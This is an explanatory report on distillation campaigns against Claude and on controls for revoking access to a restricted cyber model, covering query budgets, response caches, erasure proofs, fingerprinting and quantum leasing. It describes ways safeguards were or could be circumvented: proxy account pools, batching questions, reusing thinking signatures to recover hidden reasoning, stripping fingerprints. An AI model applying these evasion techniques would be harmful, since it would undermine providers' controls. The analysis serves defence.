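*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Somebody who wants to copy another company's model could do it like this:

1. Write a large number of prompts that exercise the skill, such as finding flaws in code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, with the reasoning behind them where possible.
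3. Throw out bad answers, for example by running the code or asking a model to grade it.
4. Train the student to make each saved answer more probable when it sees the matching prompt.

The copier needs the teacher for step 2 and sometimes for grading in step 3. Step 4 can happen months after the provider has closed the account, on machines the provider knows nothing about. A developer can also use the teacher's grades to reward a student for its own good answers, without copying the teacher's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes accounts it traced to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria.

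#### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported further campaigns by seven companies and gave exchange counts for five of them. The largest, by Alibaba, was more than ten times as large as any Anthropic had disclosed in February. The last column of this table shows how many accounts each campaign would have needed if each account could collect at most 90,000 exchanges, a figure explained below.

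| Company | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Accounts needed at 90,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | 2 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 38 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | 145 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 5 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,678 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 256 |
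| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 135 |

These counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject because it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on AI chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Other American companies report the same problem on a smaller scale. TechInformed mentions a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Google's Gemini to reveal its reasoning, and says OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

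#### What closing the accounts achieved

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the companies mostly bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of fake or stolen accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

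A ban doesn't recover the transcripts. Anthropic says Alibaba had already used them to help train three versions of its Qwen model. Companies can also get transcripts without an account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' conversations with Claude. A company that had lost its own access could presumably do the same.

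Making each transcript less useful may work better than banning accounts. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, because the full reasoning is the most valuable part for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Clubic adds that the figures come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

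Even a 99% reduction leaves many exchanges if the campaign is large enough. One per cent of 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The reduction also applies only to new collection.

The classifier wrongly blocks some requests from honest customers. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate is per request, a firm that sends 1,000 requests a day could have nearly one wrongly blocked each day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer.

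#### A query budget

If the security firm's approval lasts 90 days and the provider allows it 1,000 requests a day, the firm can save at most 1,000 × 90 = 90,000 transcripts.

The 90-day term and the daily limit are both necessary. Without a daily limit, a program that sent ten requests a second would collect about 78 million responses in 90 days. If the firm had a daily limit but no end date, it would pass a million in its third year. Renewing access restarts the count, so a provider that is worried about the total should set a limit on it that carries over between renewals.

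A user can get around a limit on the number of requests by putting 50 short questions into each one, which turns 90,000 requests into 4.5 million answers. A limit on the amount of text the model produces is harder to evade this way.

A limit of 90,000 is fairly tight for one account. A single account would have needed 100 days for the campaign against Gemini and more than 400 years for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. But the limit applies to each account separately, so a campaign can collect more by using more accounts. Collecting *Q* transcripts over *T* days, at *R* requests per account per day, takes *Q*/(*R* × *T*) accounts. Alibaba would have needed 1,678, about a third of the pool that Anthropic banned. Shorter campaigns need more accounts at once. DeepSeek would have needed 865 to collect 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days.

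A limit of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would hardly have slowed these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged around 700 exchanges in total. A provider that looks only for unusually busy accounts would miss most of these, which is why Anthropic looks for similar prompts arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

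Fast bans increase the number of accounts needed more than a lower request limit does, provided the limit also applies by the hour. If an account has to spread its 1,000 daily requests over the day and the provider closes it after two hours, it collects about 83 transcripts, so 90,000 transcripts take about 1,080 accounts. If each account can use its whole daily allowance at once, 90 accounts are enough.

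Restricted capabilities are harder to distil through many accounts, because each extra account has to pass an identity check. Creating 1,678 plausible security firms is much harder than creating 1,678 email addresses. Anthropic says it has not seen distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Still, the provider should set one limit for the whole organisation. If each of the 75 users that Anthropic's Red Team Access allows had a separate limit of 90,000 transcripts, one firm could collect 6.75 million without any fake accounts.

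When the model runs on the customer's hardware, the count also has to survive a restart. Das (2026) warns in *Beyond Attestation*, an individual's informational draft on limiting model extraction, that an attacker could restore an older snapshot of a machine to get back an allowance already used. The remedy, as with leases, is a counter that can't go down. Das concedes that anyone allowed to collect ordinary answers could still train a model on them.

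#### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek ran one of the clearest tests of distillation when it trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. A base model of the same size scored 47% after large-scale trial-and-error training without R1's examples. Nine accounts with a 90-day budget could collect 800,000 transcripts. Maths is a favourable case, though, because a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

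It is much less clear whether a student model picks up a dangerous skill that its teacher refuses to demonstrate. The evidence comes mainly from Kimi K3, an open-weight model by Moonshot, which the White House science adviser has accused of distilling Claude Fable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The US models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

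The Decoder's suggested explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit writing for Kimi K3 to learn from. This is the outlet's inference, not a finding of the two institutes. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into exploit writing.

However, Anthropic's own research found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and cyber even when the transcripts it is trained on contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. It also found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The September report gives no scores or sample sizes for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unclear.

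The two claims could both be true. A student model might learn enough general skill to help with an exploit and still fall well short of a teacher model trained to write them. In that case, blocking the dangerous answers during the approval period helps against ordinary users but not against an approved one, because the provider has agreed to give that user those answers. For the security firm, 90,000 transcripts of exploit development are probably far more useful as training material than the same number of ordinary coding sessions.

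Anthropic says that to train GLM-5.3, Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, had another US company's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions. Z.ai had tried Claude Fable before that but gave up because of its cyber safeguards. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of this ability came from the collected answers and how much from the model's other training.

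### Saved answers and caches

Saved answers preserve much less than a student model does, because they cover only questions already asked. If the security firm saved an exploit for one client's login page, it can reread the code but can't ask for a version that works on another page. Some answers may also be in caches that the provider or an intermediary runs, and a user might still be able to retrieve them.

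#### Prompt caches

Before a model answers, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers from the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions or the same document, so providers store those numbers temporarily to avoid recomputing them. In late 2025, Anthropic offered prompt caches that lasted five minutes or an hour. OpenAI normally kept its caches for up to an hour and offered up to 24 hours on some newer models.

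A revoked user gains nothing from a prompt cache that hasn't expired. The cache doesn't contain the answer, so the model still has to run and the request still has to pass the gateway. The numbers stored in the cache would be more of a concern if they left the provider's servers. Das lists them among the internal material that could make a model easier to copy.

#### Response caches

A response cache stores answers and returns them when someone asks the same question, or a very similar one, again. Companies that resell a model, or route their employees' requests through one internal gateway, can use a cache to save money. They choose how long to keep the answers.

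Suppose the security firm reaches the cyber model through a reseller that caches answers for 30 days. A tester asks for an exploit on 20 March, and the provider revokes the firm's access on 31 March. If the reseller checks its cache before contacting the provider, the firm can get the same exploit again until 19 April without the provider seeing the request. If the cache matches requests only by their text, a customer who was never approved could get the exploit too.

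A reseller should check a customer's approval before looking in its cache, so that it doesn't serve stored answers to someone whose access has ended. If it also stores each answer under the approval that permitted it, revoking that approval can delete all of those answers. The simplest rule is not to cache a restricted model's answers. A provider can request this by marking its responses "no-store", a standard web instruction not to save them, but intermediaries can ignore it.

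#### Records that the provider keeps

Providers also store whole conversations so that customers can return to them. In 2025 OpenAI's developer service kept responses for 30 days by default, and a program could retrieve them by ID. A user who loses approval for a restricted capability but keeps an ordinary account could probably still read old restricted answers. This is useful to an honest firm that has to finish a report, but a provider that suspects abuse should block the old answers along with new requests.

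Moonshot and DeepSeek found a more serious weakness in stored material. Anthropic's service returns a "thinking signature" instead of Claude's full reasoning, and uses the signature to find that reasoning again when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, both companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. The signature worked like a credential that was not tied to any one user, though it had seemed harmless to hand over because it was unreadable.

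The fix is to tie each reference to one account and one conversation and cancel it when access ends. Anthropic has moved in this direction. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists control over how reasoning moves between accounts as one of the company's three main defences.

### Finished code and reports

Finished products, such as exploits or reports, preserve the least of the capability because each serves one purpose. They can still do the most immediate harm, since someone with a working exploit for an unpatched flaw no longer needs the model.

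The earlier controls were not designed to cover material a user already has, and mostly they shouldn't. A client who paid for a security test needs to keep the report, and code that repairs a flaw should keep working after the tester's approval ends. The exception is an exploit held by a user whom the provider has cut off for abuse. Telling the software's maker about the vulnerability is better than demanding the file back, because the exploit stops working on any machine where the maker's fix is installed.

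To do this, the provider has to know what the model wrote. Anthropic exempts some organisations in its cyber programme from data retention, so after a revocation it might have no record of the exploits they obtained. A provider could ask exempt customers to report each new flaw to the software's maker within a fixed period. This would limit how long an exploit stays useful, and the provider would not have to read anyone's conversations.

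### How long a cut-off matters

A user who loses access can also switch to an open-weight model, which needs no approval but is weaker than the best closed models. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated on its page *Open-weight models* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index combining many tests. That was about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

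AISI tested cyber skills separately and published its results in July, comparing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, but it rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

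AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be a little smaller. Price won't stop a user who has lost access from switching to an open model either. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

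Suppose the provider released the cyber model on 1 April and revokes the firm's access on 30 June. If an equally capable open model appears four months after the release, the firm can download it on 1 August, having gone without the capability for about a month. If the open model takes seven months to appear, the firm goes without the capability for about four months. The later in a model's life the provider revokes access, the shorter this gap is.

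AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3, an open model released about four months later, in August, nearly equalled the restricted Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Tests by Irregular, an AI security testing company, showed a bigger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by around four months.

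The lag's effect on revocation depends on the kind of danger. When attackers and defenders compete, being four months behind is a lasting handicap, because the provider keeps releasing better models and the revoked user never gets the newest one. If the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of skill, such as being able to help make a particular weapon, revocation stops mattering once any open model reaches that level.

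Those months can still help defenders. AISI calls the lag preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards. If a software maker uses a restricted model to find a flaw in April and releases a fix in May, the flaw will already be fixed on every machine that has installed the update when an attacker gets an equally capable open model in August.

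Machines that haven't installed a published fix are still vulnerable, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. A four-month delay is ample for a browser that updates itself within days, but it does little for a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

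## Proving that a copy has been deleted or returned

A provider that revokes access to a delivered model would like proof that the user no longer has the weights, but even an honest user can't prove this when the weights are ordinary files.

Suppose the security firm holds the cyber model as a 38-gigabyte file, and on 31 March an administrator deletes it while the provider's representative watches. Somebody at the firm may have copied the file to a backup drive in January. Copying doesn't alter the original, so the deletion looks the same to the representative whether or not the backup exists. The provider also can't rule out a backup by running tests on the server or by examining a file the firm sends back.

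Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, make the same point about software in general: users can always copy ordinary programs, so ordinary cryptography can't prevent piracy. A proof becomes possible only if one of these conditions holds:

- The user has a known amount of storage and no outside help.
- Hardware that the user can't break into has held the only readable weights.
- The data is in quantum states, which nobody can in general copy.

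Contracts and inspections don't create any of these conditions. They make it riskier to keep a copy, but they don't prove that none exists.

### Filling a device's memory

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a way to clear malware from small devices such as wireless sensors. In a *proof of secure erasure*, a device shows that it has overwritten its whole memory. For an AI chip with 80 GB of memory, it would work like this:

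1. The provider generates 80 GB of random data and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip stores the data, which overwrites the model.
3. Once everything has arrived, the chip sends it all back, and the provider compares it with the original.

Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that returns all 80 GB has no room for anything else. If it had kept even one kilobyte of the weights, it would be missing about 8,000 bits of the random data and could return them correctly only by chance. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the data takes about 64 seconds each way. Perito and Tsudik's sensor took about as long to receive 644 kilobytes because its radio was slow.

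The chip can send back a short checksum that depends on a secret key, instead of all the random data. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the chip can't start the calculation until it has stored the rest. With an ordinary checksum, the chip could update the result as each piece arrived and then discard the piece.

Perito and Tsudik also suggest checking only a random sample of the memory. A 38 GB model would displace 47.5% of the random data, so checking 20 random blocks would miss the model about once in 400,000 tests. The same check would almost certainly miss an unlocking key of a few hundred kilobytes.

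#### Hidden disks and outside helpers

The firm can defeat this test by copying the weights to a disk before erasing the chip, then copying them back after it passes. Filling 30 terabytes at the same speed would take less than seven hours, so the provider could extend the test to every disk in the server, but it can't test a disk it doesn't know about.

A chip could also pass the test while keeping the weights by forwarding the random data to a second computer, which stores it and computes the reply. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates with nobody else during the test. All protocols of this kind made that assumption until 2019, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025).

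Protocols published in 2024 remove the need to assume that the device gets no outside help, by timing a series of quick questions and answers. Consulting a helper 100 kilometres away would delay each answer by at least two-thirds of a millisecond, because no signal travels faster than light. For a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed rounds can show that it has erased 90% of that memory, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that cheating goes undetected.

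This works well for malware, because a sensor is safe once its own memory is clean, even if copies of the malware exist elsewhere. But with model weights, the provider is worried about copies elsewhere, and the firm can make them before the test starts.

The methods are also far from ready for AI hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. One protocol saves bandwidth by having the device compute the filler data from a short seed, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size. Moving from 440 kilobytes to 80 GB would multiply that time by about 33 billion.

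A *proof of space*, which shows that someone has reserved a given amount of storage, is not a good substitute for a proof of erasure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that existing versions need considerably more memory than the amount they prove is in use. Old data could survive in the memory that the proof doesn't cover.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test on an Nvidia H100. The test stored 60 GB of random data in the chip's memory and requested a result computed from that data at random times. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data off the chip, which made the replies detectably slower.

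Monfared and colleagues present the test as statistical evidence, not cryptographic proof, and didn't measure how often it would be wrong. It could help show that a particular chip isn't running a large model. But the owner would have to give up most of the chip's memory while the checks continued, and could still run the model on another chip.

#### Recording everything that leaves

The provider could rule out an earlier copy only with a record of everything that had left the site since the weights arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such a record for checking compliance with international AI agreements. Devices on every data cable into or out of a data centre would hash all traffic, producing short values that identify the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. A gateway would also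 remove hidden signals, such as a message encoded in the timing of network traffic.

A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The record covers only the cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks. Two governments that distrust each other might accept all this, but a security firm seems unlikely to accept it for one leased model.

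### Erasure statements from protected hardware

Deletion is easier to prove when a leased model runs only inside a trusted execution environment. The firm never has readable weights, so once the runtime erases the key and the decrypted weights, the firm has nothing it can use. The hardware can then sign a statement that the runtime has erased them.

The lease will expire anyway, so the signed statement is mainly useful for ending access early. Suppose the provider revokes a 30-day lease on day 3, while the firm's machine is offline. The machine could keep running the model for another 27 days. An honest firm can tell the runtime to erase everything immediately and send the provider the statement, perhaps on a memory stick. A hostile firm won't do this, so if no statement arrives, the provider should assume the model is still running.

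As with leases, a fresh random number stops the firm from sending an old statement, and a counter that can't go down stops it from restoring a saved lease afterwards.

Hardware makers have already built some of what this requires. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the protected mode in Nvidia's AI chips, describes how the driver overwrites memory when freeing it. The driver splits a large area into chunks and sends a signed command for each chunk to a separate security processor. In *PURE* (2019), De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues built proofs of erasure for much smaller devices, based on an attestation design they had already checked mathematically.

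However, a correct statement that the weights were erased on day 3 doesn't rule out a theft on day 2. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that in Nvidia's protected mode, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Access rules keep other programs out, but an attacker who gets around them can read the weights directly. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia does not intend the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker who has stolen the hardware's signing key could also forge the erasure statement.

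### Deletion clauses and audits

A provider that delivers the weights as ordinary files has to rely on the user's promise to delete them. Under Meta's Llama 3 Community License, a typical example, Meta can terminate the licence if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. The licence doesn't require the user to certify the deletion or give Meta a right to inspect. The deletion clause also doesn't mention versions that the user has fine-tuned, so the parties could dispute whether the user may keep them.

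A provider of a restricted model could ask for much more. Its contract with the security firm might require the firm to:

- keep a list of every machine, backup and employee with a copy;
- delete all copies within 14 days of termination, including fine-tuned and unlocked versions;
- send a certificate of destruction, signed by a senior manager, that says what the firm deleted, when and how;
- allow an independent auditor to inspect its systems for a year afterwards;
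- pay a fixed penalty for any copy that it kept.

The list of copies has to start on the day the weights arrive, because an auditor who comes a year later can't easily reconstruct who copied what. The deletion certificate is useful even if nobody checks it, because a careful manager will probably have somebody search old laptops and backups, where accidental copies tend to remain, before signing.

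An audit can find a copy but can't prove that none exists, so its main value is as a deterrent. Suppose keeping the model is worth $200,000 to a firm, and an audit would find a hidden copy one time in 20. If the firm cares only about money, it will keep the copy unless the penalty exceeds $4 million. A small firm may not have $4 million, and one that plans to close or move abroad may not expect to pay.

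### Fingerprints that identify a leaker

If a retained copy appears in public, a *fingerprint* may show whose copy it was. The provider trains each customer's version to give unusual answers to a different set of secret questions, because a fingerprint shared by every copy can prove only who owns the model. It can then put the questions to a suspect model without seeing the weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing shared models, notes that proving ownership, identifying which recipient's copy leaked and surviving modification are distinct capabilities.

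Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, inserted 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without significantly reducing its performance. Each fingerprint pairs a question that looks like ordinary English with a plausible one-word answer that the model would rarely choose. In a test with 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived further training on unrelated instructions.

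Customers who work together could compare their copies and avoid any question that the copies answer differently. To counter this, the provider can assign each fingerprint to a random selection of customers, so that colluding customers share some. In tests with 2,048 copies, this method identified at least one of three colluders almost every time, provided each copy had about 500 fingerprints. Larger groups are much harder to catch. The paper's formula for a guaranteed result requires about 25 times as many fingerprints for four colluders as for three.

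Fingerprinting each customer's copy of a model used to require a separate training run. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into a small change to the model's weights. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

#### Ordinary changes and deliberate removal

Tests of how well fingerprints survive ordinary changes to a model don't fully agree. *DNF* (2026) reports that after two more rounds of fine-tuning, an earlier scheme, Chain & Hash, no longer worked at all, while another, Instructional Fingerprinting, still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) also found that fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash, but that a version of Instructional Fingerprinting gave unreliable results, and that merging the model with another quickly erased both. The two papers used different training data, which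 may explain part of the disagreement.

Each of these papers also proposes its own scheme, which does well in the paper's own tests. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) does the same, and reports that its fingerprints survive fine-tuning, merging, removing some of the weights and storing them less precisely. A provider should wait for independent tests before relying on any of these schemes.

Deliberate attacks are much more effective. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against an attacker who runs a stolen model as a public service and knows how the scheme works but not its secret questions. The attacks defeated eight schemes every time, including the one that held 24,576 fingerprints. They succeeded 94% of the time against the ninth and 65% against the tenth.

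A model that has memorised fingerprint answers gives them a much higher probability than ordinary answers. An attacker can exploit this by having the service avoid the most likely word whenever its probability is unusually high, and other users notice little difference.

Fingerprints are still useful against people who don't take such precautions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues mention miqu-1-70b, an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access and that an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face in 2024. A separate fingerprint for each early user could have narrowed the search for the leaker, but it wouldn't have removed the model from the internet. And if the security firm runs its retained copy only in its own server room, the provider can't ask it the secret questions.

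### Quantum deletion and leasing

The copying argument fails for quantum data because there is no general way to copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring a *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can also destroy information it holds. Cryptographers have used these properties to design proofs that a user has deleted data or returned a program.

#### Certified deletion

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, describe an encrypted message that the recipient can provably delete. In simplified form, it works like this:

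1. The sender encodes random bits in qubits, using one of two methods for each, A or B. The recipient doesn't know which. Measuring a qubit by the wrong method gives a random result and destroys the bit.
2. The sender uses the A bits to encrypt the message and keeps a record of the B bits as a check.
3. To read the message, the recipient needs a key that shows which qubits use method A.
4. To delete the message instead, the recipient measures every qubit by method B and sends back the results. This destroys the A bits, and the sender compares the rest with its record.

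A recipient who secretly measured everything by method A to save the message would get each check bit right only half the time, so the chance of getting 100 check bits all right is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The sender can allow a few errors for imperfect equipment. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that after a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even if the recipient later obtains the key.

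Broadbent and Islam compare certified deletion to returning a locked safe, which proves something only if the recipient never had the safe and its key at the same time. A firm that has run the model has had both the encrypted model and its key, so certified deletion can't prove that the firm kept no copy. It could help with a user whose access has lapsed but who has stored an encrypted new version in the hope that the key will leak.

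Even then, the provider would have to put the weights themselves into qubits. Protecting only the short content key would take far fewer qubits, but the user could keep the ordinary encrypted weights and wait for another customer to leak that key. With Broadbent and Islam's method, a 38 GB model would need at least 304 billion qubits, one for each bit. The sender and recipient only need to prepare and measure single qubits, which existing equipment can do, but the recipient would have to keep all the qubits intact until the deletion, possibly for months.

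*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key and attribute-based encryption, and to senders with only ordinary communication links. These versions make certified deletion easier to use, but they don't help if the user has already decrypted the data.

#### Secure software leasing

Ananth and La Placa introduced *secure software leasing*, in which the provider encodes a program in a quantum state, and the user runs it and later returns it. If the returned state passes the provider's check, the user should no longer be able to run the program. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (2020) calls this finite-term security. With infinite-term security, the user never has to return the program but still can't turn one working copy into two.

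The guarantee covers only leftover copies that run by the provider's official method, so a pirate might get around it by converting the program into a form that runs differently. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) notes that leasing, unlike the stricter goal of *copy protection*, doesn't prevent users from making equivalent copies.

Ananth and La Placa also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no leasing method can work for all programs, even among those that nobody could reconstruct from their outputs alone. Their counterexample is a program that reveals its own code to anyone who has a working version, but not to someone who can only send it inputs. The proof doesn't rule out leasing for particular kinds of program.

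The known constructions cover very simple programs and some cryptographic ones. Ananth and La Placa's method works for certain programs that answer "no" to almost every input. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) covers programs that do a calculation and answer "yes" only if the result matches a secret value. A password check is the simplest example. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) shows how to lease such programs without relying on unproven assumptions.

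Recent work, including *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) and *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026), is mostly about cryptographic functions. *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (2025) points out that most results still assume an attacker who holds only one quantum copy. A provider with many customers would need protection against users who combine their copies.

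Of these ideas, leasing a decryption key is probably the closest to something a model provider could use. But a provider can already exclude a firm by re-keying, which leaves the firm in much the same position as if it had returned its key.

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers offers a way to lease a whole language model, which is far harder than leasing a password check. A password check has one secret and two possible answers, whereas a model gives useful answers to an enormous range of questions. The firm would also have to run the model on a quantum computer, and current machines are many orders of magnitude too small to hold 38 GB. Even if leasing were possible, the firm could save the model's answers as ordinary text before returning the model.
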